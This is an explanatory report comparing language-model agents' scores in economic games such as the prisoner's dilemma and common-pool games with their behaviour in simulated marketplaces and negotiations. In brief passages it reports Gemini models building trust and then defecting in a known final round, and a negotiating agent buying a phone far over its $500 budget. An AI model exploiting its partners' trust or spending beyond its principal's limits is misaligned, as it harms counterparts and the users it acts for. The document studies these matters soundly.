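# Marketplace and Field Experiments with Interacting AI Agents, Compared with Game Predictions

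## What games measure and what counts as a match

A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions, by sending messages or using software tools, usually for a person or a firm. During 2025 and 2026, researchers had these agents buy, sell, haggle and share resources with one another, mostly in simulated markets and in a few cases with real goods. Other researchers had already been scoring language models for some years in short games from economics, mainly the prisoner's dilemma, and reporting how often each model cooperates. These scores would be more useful if they could be used to predict behaviour in markets, for example if a user could infer from a model's 70 per cent cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma how it would act when selling a bicycle to another agent.

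One such sale took place in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long office market in which the company's models traded employees' belongings on their behalf. The market ran in several parallel versions, and the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 acted for the seller and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A cooperation rate of 70 per cent in a game does not obviously predict either price, and it does not settle whether the bike sells or whether the seller's agent mentions the faulty latch.

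In economics, the principal is the person or firm an agent acts for. The price matters to the principal, since the model keeps none of the money. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare telling an agent what one wants to writing a complete contract, which is impossible because some cases are always left open. The agent then settles those cases in its own way. They acknowledge that in several experiments language models chose much as textbook economic agents do. But they think the evidence is too limited for economists to keep their existing economic models and just relabel the people in them as AI agents, partly because small differences between agents and humans can grow when many agents interact.

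### Two social dilemmas

A stylized game isolates one kind of choice in a short decision problem with fixed moves and stated payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used the standard payoffs. Both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, earning 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each when they could have had 3. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

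The common-pool game extends the problem to a group. In the version that Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, gave to language models, ten players share a pool of 100 units and each takes between 0 and 10. Whatever they leave triples in value and returns to all ten in equal parts. If player i takes x_i and the group takes X in total, player i earns

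x_i + 3(100 − X)/10.

Each further unit a player takes adds 1 point to its own earnings and removes 3 from the return shared equally among the ten players. The taker loses 0.3 of that return, so it gains 0.7 overall. The other nine lose 0.3 each, or 2.7 in total, so the group loses 2 points. This holds however much the others take, so a player that cares only about its own points takes ten units. If all ten players do this, each earns 10 points, compared with 30 if nobody takes anything.

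A Nash equilibrium, as defined in John Nash's *Equilibrium points in n person games*, is a set of strategies from which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own. A Pareto optimum is an outcome that cannot be made better for one player without making it worse for another. Welfare is the total value that all parties obtain. Theorists sometimes give some players more weight in that total (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*), but the figures below weight everyone equally.

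| Outcome | Payoffs | Welfare | Share of best total | Nash equilibrium | Pareto optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 100% | no | yes |
| Dilemma: one defects | 5 and 0 | 5 | 83% | no | yes |
| Dilemma: both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 33% | yes | no |
| Pool: nobody takes | 30 each | 300 | 100% | no | yes |
| Pool: one takes ten, the rest nothing | 37 for the taker, 27 for each other player | 280 | 93% | no | yes |
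| Pool: all take ten | 10 each | 100 | 33% | yes | no |

As the last column shows, the 5/0 outcome is a Pareto optimum by the strict definition, because any change that helps the player with 0 hurts the player with 5. Kumar and colleagues score models by their distance from the Pareto optimum, but they use the term for the outcome with the highest total. Adding up points assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that standard game theory makes no such comparison between players. Market experiments mostly add up money, which has the same weakness in a milder form.

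### What a cooperation rate leaves out

Researchers usually have a model play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against one opponent, so that each side can reward or punish what the other did before. Affonso used ten rounds and told the models so. In theory, rational players who know which round is last should defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a rational player defects then. Cooperating in round nine therefore brings no later reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. A model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time is plainly not following this reasoning.

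The percentage does not show what the model is doing instead. A model that cooperates at random 70 per cent of the time, whoever it faces, averages 0.3 points a round against an opponent that always defects, while the opponent averages 3.8. Another model might play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its opponent's previous move. If it plays ten rounds against each of three opponents, two that always cooperate and one that always defects, it cooperates in 21 rounds out of 30, so its cooperation rate is also 70 per cent. But the defector exploits it only in the first round, and over the ten rounds tit-for-tat averages 0.9 points to the defector's 1.4. A principal would much rather send the tit-for-tat model to a market with strangers in it.

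An agent's score therefore depends on which other agents it plays. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents, starts from the premise that in such games one can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of other agents. The score can also depend on which games are chosen. The 71.5 per cent that Affonso reports for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, is an average over ten different games against scripted opponents.

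### The bicycle as a bargaining problem

Trade can take the form of a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of Bill and Rose, who each own a cap but would prefer the other's. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each ends up with 3, and if both refuse, each ends up with 1. If only one hands over a cap, that player has nothing and the other has both caps, worth 4. A bicycle sale works the same way if the buyer can ride off without paying.

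Most markets prevent a buyer from keeping both the money and the goods. In Anthropic's experiment, the employees met in person to exchange what their agents had agreed on, so anyone who kept both would have had to explain it to a colleague. When something outside the agents secures the exchange, the temptation to cheat that the prisoner's dilemma measures is largely gone. The agents still have to find each other, describe the goods and settle a price.

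The price divides a surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Nobody recorded the true limits for the folding bike, but suppose the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. The surplus is then $50. At $65 the seller gains $35 and the buyer $15; at $38 the seller gains $8 and the buyer $42. Total welfare is $50 in both cases and falls to zero only if the agents fail to agree.

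Two games isolate this kind of bargaining, and Affonso included both. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of 100 tokens and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about tokens prefers 1 to 0, so in theory the proposer offers 1 and the responder accepts. In the Nash demand game, both players name a share at the same time. They receive what they asked for if the demands total 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Any two demands that total exactly 100 form a Nash equilibrium, whether they are 50 and 50 or 90 and 10. Demands of 100 and 100 are also an equilibrium, because although both players get nothing, neither can gain by asking for less. With so many equilibria, it is hard to predict from theory how the players will divide the tokens.

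A seller might want a stubborn agent for this. Hadfield and Koh cite an old result from bargaining theory that a principal often does better by delegating to someone less desperate for a deal. They also see a danger if everyone does this. Two agents that are each told to demand 60 tokens will both get none. Such stubbornness seems to be separate from cooperativeness, at least in Affonso's data, where the more cooperative models did not ask for less. For selling the bicycle, a score from the demand game would therefore be a better guide than the 70 per cent, if one were available.

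### Two meanings of "game prediction"

People use the phrase "game prediction" for two different things. A theoretical prediction states what rational players would do given the payoffs, and one can work it out without running a model. A behavioural prediction states that a particular model will act elsewhere much as it did in a game. In the common pool, the theoretical prediction is that every player takes ten. If a certain model took only three, the behavioural prediction is that it will show restraint elsewhere too. If its agents later use up a shared computing budget, only the theoretical prediction will have been right, and if they hold back, only the behavioural one will have been.

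Predictions from game theory and from models' past play both rest on assumptions about what the agents want. Theory treats the payoffs as a full description of what they want. A model's past play also depends on its instructions. *CoopEval* tells each model to maximise its own total points, whereas Affonso gave models the rules without a system prompt (the standing instructions that developers normally place before a conversation). A shopping agent told to get its user a good deal may resemble the models in *CoopEval* more than those in Affonso's study.

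A prediction of a model's behaviour in one game may not hold even when the same game is worded differently. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested this in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, using seven one-shot tasks, including the ultimatum game. They wrote many versions of each task, changing the framing and style but not the payoffs. For each model, they fitted a rule that predicted its choices from the payoffs in some of the versions, then compared it on a held-out version with a rule fitted directly to that version. The two rules should have done equally well if only payoffs affected the model's choices, but the transferred rule often did worse. The five models were small or are now dated, and the rule transferred better for DeepSeek-R1, the one built for step-by-step reasoning, than for the others, so the problem may be smaller in current models. However, a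 marketplace changes much more than the wording, since it adds conversation, private information, a choice of partners and a principal's instructions.

### Outcomes and matches

To test whether a game score predicted a result, one must first specify the result. Cooperation, as Kumar and colleagues use the term, is a willingness to accept a personal loss for the benefit of a group. Exploitation occurs when one party gains by using another's weakness, ignorance or trust, and the other loses. Welfare, as above, is the total across all parties. An outcome can be good by one of these measures and bad by another. When one player defects against a cooperator, the cooperator is exploited, but welfare is still 83 per cent of the best possible. Ten players who empty the common pool lose two thirds of the best possible welfare without exploiting one another. Two rival sellers who keep their prices high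 together are cooperating, but their customers pay more. The $38 bicycle is harder to classify. The low price cost the seller money but need not have reduced total welfare, and whether it was exploitation depends on whether the buyer's agent profited from a weaker opponent or the seller simply wanted to get rid of the bicycle.

A game and a setting can also agree to different degrees. Suppose models A, B and C take 2, 5 and 9 units in the common-pool game, and each later draws on a real shared budget divided into the same units. If they again take about 2, 5 and 9, the result is a level match, because the amounts are about the same. If they take 6, 8 and 10, it is a rank match, because the amounts differ but the order of the models is the same. A direction match requires only that a difference keep its sign, for instance that A still takes less than C, whatever B takes.

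Economists have long disagreed about how closely laboratory experiments with people need to match behaviour outside the lab. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) argue in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that for most studies only the direction of a result needs to carry over, because experimenters are looking for general principles of behaviour. That seems a fair standard for a claim such as "punishment reduces overuse". It could also be enough for a firm choosing between two models, but a firm that wants to know how much money its agent will lose needs the level to match too. A level match often can't be defined here, because a percentage of cooperative moves and a price in dollars are measured on different scales.

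The weaker matches are also easier to get by luck. With two models, rank and direction are the same. A random guess at the full order is right half the time with two models, one time in six with three, and less than once in three million with ten. Many of the market experiments compare only a few models, so a match in one of them is modest evidence until other experiments repeat it.

All of this requires a game score for the model that did the trading. Often the closest available is a score for an older or smaller model from the same developer, which can be very misleading. In Affonso's games, for example, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from about half to almost zero within a few generations. Comparisons below are labeled indirect when no score exists for the exact model in the experiment.

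## How current models play cooperation and bargaining games

The largest set of game scores for recent models, published by Affonso in April 2026, covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with 51,906 trials. Each cooperation rate is an average over ten of these games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games in which four players pay into a common pot, a shared resource that collapses if players harvest too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 per cent of people go.

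Cooperation rates run from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, near the middle of that range. The models differed much less in pure coordination games, where the standard deviation across all 25 models was only 6 per cent of the mean, and they also played auctions in similar ways. The choice of developer should therefore matter more when agents share a budget than when they submit sealed bids.

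The table gives Affonso's figures for some of the models, as percentages. The last two columns show how often a model cooperated right after its opponent cooperated or defected.

| Model | Opponents | Cooperation rate | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | scripts | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | scripts | 70.4 | 90.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | scripts | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
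| Gemini 3 Flash | scripts and models | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | scripts | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | scripts | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | scripts and models | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | scripts | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | scripts | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | scripts and models | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | scripts and models | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

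Even the most cooperative models rarely cooperated with an opponent that had just defected. Opus 4.6 played something close to tit-for-tat, and GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its opponent did. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, so an opponent could have done well by defecting against it.

### Large and small Claude models

The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 matters here because Anthropic's office market compared the two models. Haiku's cooperation rate was 39.8 per cent, or 39.3 per cent with extended reasoning. The four larger Claude models scored between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative.

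The large and small models faced different opponents. The nine frontier models played only scripted strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy. Haiku and 15 other models, most of them cheap, also played one another, five times per pairing. Several of these models almost always defected. Opponents cooperated in about 73 per cent of their moves against Opus 4.5, compared with about 50 per cent against Haiku, and both models react strongly to the opponent's last move.

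The conditional rates in the table allow a rough correction for differences in opponents. After the first round, Haiku cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds and Opus 4.5 in 67 per cent. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent. By this estimate, the opponents account for about half of the gap. The estimate may overcorrect, because a cooperative model also draws more cooperation from a script like tit-for-tat. Opus is probably the more cooperative of the two, since it returned cooperation 90 per cent of the time and Haiku 69 per cent, but the difference is smaller than the headline rates suggest.

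The single trials also make the frontier scores imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 64 to 79 per cent, so the scores can't reliably rank the four larger Claude models.

### Changes between versions

Cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini, 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 for GPT-5 Nano. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3. Affonso presents these as trends, but the larger models don't fit them well. Cooperation rose from 23.0 per cent for GPT-5.3 to 48.4 for GPT-5.4, and fell from 56.2 for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

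### The last round

The game had a known end after round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47 to 1.5 per cent, while Opus 4.6's hardly changed, going from 56 to 57 per cent. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a known last round.

Affonso reads the Gemini pattern as building up trust and then exploiting it, and the Opus pattern as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake. The second reading is doubtful. A model that copies its opponent's previous move will still do so in round ten unless it considers that the game is ending, and Affonso concedes that the Claude models may not have reasoned backwards from the end. The larger Claude models also did not all behave alike, as Sonnet 4.5 fell from 61 per cent to 32. If these models valued cooperation for its own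 sake, one would expect them to cooperate in a single round with a stranger as well.

### A single round

In *CoopEval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning, played four dilemmas. Each of the six models could face any of the six, including itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

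In the traveler's dilemma, both players name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each player receives that price. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives the lower price minus $2. Two players who name $5 get $5 each, but if one drops to $4, that player gets $6. For the same reason, it is better to name $3 if the other player names $4, and $2 if the other names $3, so rational players end up with $2 each.

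The trust game has an investor and a partner. If the investor invests and the partner shares the returns, each gets 10. If the partner keeps everything instead, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If the investor doesn't invest and the partner would not have shared, both get 4. The partner does better by keeping everything, and an investor who expects this won't invest. In the public goods game, three players each have one point. A contributed point grows to 1.5 and is split equally among all three, so the contributor gets back only half a point.

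All the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected in the single-round games. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, though it contributed only about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that nearly always defected, although it had cooperated in 69 per cent of Affonso's rounds. The instruction to maximise points may explain part of the difference. But when *CoopEval* repeated the games with the same instruction, much of the cooperation came back, so playing only one round is probably the main cause of the defection.

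*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, including newer ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. All but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. None of the studies here covers the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

Kundu and colleagues then told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Such similarity is relevant to any market in which many principals use the same model. Six of the nine models defected at 0 per cent and cooperated fully once the score reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. Some of them treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and most often assumed that it would otherwise defect. If that chance is p, cooperating in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma then yields 2p on average and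 defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when p is above one half.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one player's choice does not cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80, then fell back to zero at higher scores. With only ten samples per score, the exact shape of this curve is uncertain, but Haiku clearly did not cooperate with a player it had been told was identical to it.

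### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* mainly compares mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. In the simplest, the same players meet repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Suppose both follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". In the prisoner's dilemma above, each earns 2 points a round for an expected five rounds, or 10 points. A player who instead defects at once earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the expected four that follow, or 7. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least one half.

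With reputation, players meet a new partner each round and can see that partner's recent record and, in a fuller version, how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. With mediation, players may let a third party decide for them, using a rule everyone knows in advance. A useful rule in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

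In theory, each mechanism can sustain full cooperation among rational players, although the proof for the simpler kind of reputation uses a weaker notion of equilibrium. In practice, some mechanisms worked much better than others. The next table gives the average payoff across all four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs became more common and the others died out.

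| Mechanism in *CoopEval* | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The weak result for reputation is the most relevant to markets, because many of them rely on reviews. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, and showing them more of the record reduced cooperation further. The researchers suspect that the models handle long histories badly. They also point out that a few defectors can damage everyone's record, because a player who punishes a defector looks like a defector to the next partner.

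Selection improved results when a mechanism such as a mediator or contract was in place. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator, and as they became rarer, the remaining models did better. This is encouraging for markets where users switch to whichever agent earns the most, provided something like a contract already exists, because without one, selection removed the few cooperators.

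Contracts also shifted points from some models to others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 with a wide margin of error. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. This problem typically faded once selection had reduced the numbers of GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which occasionally defected.

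### Longer memory

Most of these games last around ten rounds or fewer, whereas agents in a long-running group may build up a record of hundreds of interactions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a record in *The Memory Curse*. Seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, played the same four kinds of dilemma against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The agents knew that another round was very likely and had instructions to maximise their long-term total. The researchers varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from none to 80.

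With no history, the models mostly defected in the public goods and trust games, and one or two rounds of history usually raised cooperation sharply. Beyond that, more history lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or above in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time with two rounds of history and 21 per cent with 80. The effect could also differ between games for the same model. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma with any amount of history, but its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 75 per cent to 4 per cent as the history grew.

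Liu and colleagues tested whether cooperation declined because of the record's length or its content. In the trust game, they still showed the models 80 rounds of history but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way, so the decline comes mostly from the defections in the record. Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time in its hardest game when it answered directly, but 7 per cent of the time when it had to reason first.

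They also trained Mistral-7B on samples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds, taken only from the public goods game. Its cooperation rate with 80 rounds of history then rose to 96 to 100 per cent in all four games. The researchers take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects against the decline. They may be right, but 98 per cent of the training samples ended in a cooperative move, so the model could have simply learned to cooperate.

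Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation rate depends heavily on the set-up. The model cooperated in 20 per cent of Affonso's rounds, but in essentially every round of Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma when it could see at least one past round. The first figure covers ten games and many kinds of opponent, which explains some of the difference. The instruction to think of the long term and the prospect of an almost endless game probably explain much of the rest. Since the same model's rate can vary this much between sets of games, rates in games should rarely match those in markets. Kumar and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring models on their own six games and then putting the same models to work in teams.

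### Bargaining

In the Nash demand game, Affonso found that Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 of the 100 tokens. Two players with demands in this range always reach agreement, but they leave 18 to 36 tokens unclaimed. In a sale, nothing goes unclaimed, so a model that asks for little would leave more money to the other side at its principal's expense.

Affonso argues that how much a model demands in bargaining is separate from how cooperative it is, because average demands in matches between models stayed between 32 and 51 tokens whatever the cooperation rate. This evidence is weak because the larger Claude models, which are the most cooperative, did not take part in those matches. Affonso also reports that OpenAI's newest models demanded more and offered less than Anthropic's, which is what one would expect if cooperative models bargained less aggressively.

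Negotiation experiments in which agents converse suggest that capability is the more important factor. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts with some of the relevant information kept private. Their performance was compared with a theoretical result that rational agents in this position agree within two rounds whenever a deal can benefit both. More capable models realised more of the available surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

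Capability also affects who gets the surplus. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more in retail negotiations than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. Some losses came from the agents' own mistakes. One agent negotiated the price of an iPhone down from about $1,000 to $900 and bought it, although its budget was $500.

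The blog post *LLMs better sellers than buyers* summarises AgenticPay, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, with more than 110 negotiation tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest overall of five models, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, and all three closed every deal. Opus 4.5 was also more cooperative than Gemini 3 Flash in Affonso's games, so a high cooperation rate did not stop it from bargaining well. But this compares only two models, and they faced different opponents in Affonso's study.

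It is less clear how the stronger agents win. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents negotiating over several issues what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information and used it early in their reasoning, but their deals did not reliably improve. They often conceded what the other side valued without asking for something they valued in return. Opening offers largely determined the final agreements. When agents had to state what they wanted in return for each concession, their moves looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

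If opening offers matter this much, a principal's instructions could matter more than the choice of model. An international competition at MIT tested instructions directly by having entrants write the prompts for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan reports that across more than 180,000 negotiations, warm agents did better overall, while aggressive agents won good terms but failed to reach a deal more often. *PieArena* (2026) compared agents with people on business-school cases, using 167 sessions with people and over 25,000 negotiations between agents, and found that the best agents performed at the level of MBA students.

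Yale University has since announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, meant to show which model comes out ahead and why. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) noted that the announcement did not name the models or the winner.

### Five predictions

The game results suggest five predictions for markets and groups. All of them concern ranks or directions, not levels.

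1. Where agents draw on a shared resource and meet repeatedly, models with high cooperation rates will leave more for others than models with low ones. The larger Claude models should therefore do better than GPT-5 Nano or GPT-5 Mini. If the order of the models is unrelated to their game scores, or reversed, the prediction is wrong.

2. Enforceable agreements will raise total welfare more than reviews or public records do. An experiment in which reviews work as well as contracts would contradict this, as would one in which self-interested strangers cooperate in a single encounter without any mechanism. Researchers have since tried some of these mechanisms in a goods market.

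3. In a sale, the more capable model will get the better price, even if it is also the more cooperative one. Opus 4.5 should thus outsell Haiku 4.5. If cooperative models are in fact soft bargainers, Opus could get the worse prices. The folding bicycle fits the prediction, but it is one sale.

4. In long-running groups where agents can see the full record, cooperation will decline after the first defections. This is the least certain of the five, since it rests on open-weight models that are smaller or older than the ones in most market experiments. Groups that cooperate as much late in a run as early on, despite some cheating, would count against it.

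5. When agents know that an interaction is about to end, the Gemini 3 models will abandon cooperation abruptly and Claude Opus will not. The prediction fails if Gemini agents keep their agreements to the end or if Opus agents break theirs in the final period.

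## Magentic Marketplace: simulated customers and businesses

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which every customer and every business has its own agent. The customers order either Mexican food or home improvement services. Because the researchers set all the prices and preferences, they can work out the best deal open to each customer and compare it with the deal the agent made. Nobody can judge the $65 price of the folding bicycle this way, because nobody recorded the most the buyer would have paid or the least the seller would have accepted.

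### How the market works

A central server connects the agents. Each agent first registers, and businesses add a short description of themselves. An agent can then ask the server which actions it may take. The five actions are searching, sending a text message, sending an order proposal, paying, and collecting messages. Only customers' agents search and pay, and only businesses' agents send order proposals, which list items, quantities and prices. A business has to wait for a customer's agent to write to it.

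A search returns the names and descriptions of businesses, so the customer's agent has to ask about prices and amenities such as live music. The business's agent does not know the customer's budget. According to the software's documentation, Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol*, agents check for new messages periodically. An agent can therefore pay for the first proposal it finds before others arrive.

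Bansal and colleagues generate synthetic customers and businesses from a list of items, each with an average price and a spread around it. They give each customer one to three items and one or two required amenities, and a language model turns these requirements into a request in ordinary English. No customer's order is contained in another's, so a proposal tailored to one customer will not satisfy another. For each customer, the program generates several businesses that sell the right items along with others, at independently drawn prices. Only some have the required amenities. The small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the medium one has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

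### One customer's order

One sample customer, Alice Babel, wants a crispy flautas plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her record gives a price of $10.99 for the dish. An order that meets all of a customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. The customer's utility is

U = V × F − P,

where V is the value of a satisfactory order, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it does not, and P is the price. If $10.99 is also the average price of the dish, V is $21.98 for Alice.

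Suppose Alice's agent searches for flautas and asks three restaurants about price, seating and music. Each restaurant replies with a proposal. The restaurants in this table are made-up examples.

| Restaurant | Price | Has both amenities | Alice's utility | Restaurant's revenue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8.99 | no | −$8.99 | $8.99 | $0 |
| B | $11.99 | yes | $9.99 | $11.99 | $21.98 |
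| C | $9.99 | yes | $11.99 | $9.99 | $21.98 |

The agent should choose restaurant C. It pays by sending the number of C's proposal, and the server records a simulated payment of $9.99. Alice's utility is then $11.99, the highest she could get. The agents' results are measured against the optimal consumer welfare, which is the sum of every customer's highest possible utility.

Bansal and colleagues also calculated three weaker benchmarks. In Alice's case, a buyer who picks at random among restaurants that serve the dish would average $4.33. A buyer who picks the cheapest of these would choose restaurant A and lose $8.99. A buyer who picks at random between the two restaurants that meet every requirement would average $10.99.

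Consumer welfare excludes what the businesses earn. The last column shows that restaurants B and C are equally good if revenue counts too and costs do not. Paying B's higher price only moves $2 from Alice to the restaurant, whereas an order from A creates no value. A fall in consumer welfare can therefore mean that customers paid more, bought the wrong thing, or both.

### Search results and welfare

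The first experiment compared two kinds of search. With perfect search, the agent receives the three businesses that best match the request and only has to ask them for the remaining details. With lexical search, the agent writes its own queries and gets pages of ten results, matched on menu items.

With lexical search, all the commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did better than choosing either a random business or the lowest-priced one among those with the right items. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum and beat even random choice among fully suitable businesses.

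Results for the open models varied more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B outperformed GPT-4o in the restaurant market under both kinds of search, but the open models' performance generally dropped more when they had to search for themselves. Qwen3-14B did badly throughout. It sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought from several businesses without any apparent criterion.

In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the medium restaurant market. Welfare fell for every model as the number of results increased, even though an agent can read a hundred descriptions faster than a person can read three. The table uses approximate figures from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web summary of the experiments, which gives the optimal welfare as about 2,200, or about $22 per customer.

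| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Share of optimum | Welfare with 100 results | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 91% | 1,100 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 84% | 1,700 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 82% | 600 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 77% | 1,350 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 70% | 1,450 | 66% |

The summary's text gives 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the 44 per cent fall that Bansal and colleagues report. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in this experiment, so it probably could have done better.

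Contacting more businesses did not prevent the decline. With 100 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than 110 messages per customer and GPT-5 about 40, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o sent around ten or fewer and lost the least welfare. Claude Sonnet 4 also sent few messages, but it often wrote to businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted.

The models' ranking also changed. GPT-5 was first with 3 results and fourth with 100, while GPT-4o moved from last to second. The two rankings are almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.2). A game profile that matched the ranking in one version of this market would therefore not have matched it in the other, although the customers, restaurants and task were the same.

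### The first proposal

Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the decline comes from a habit that they measured separately. When several businesses sent proposals, the customer's agent usually accepted the one that arrived first. Microsoft gives these rates:

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
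| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
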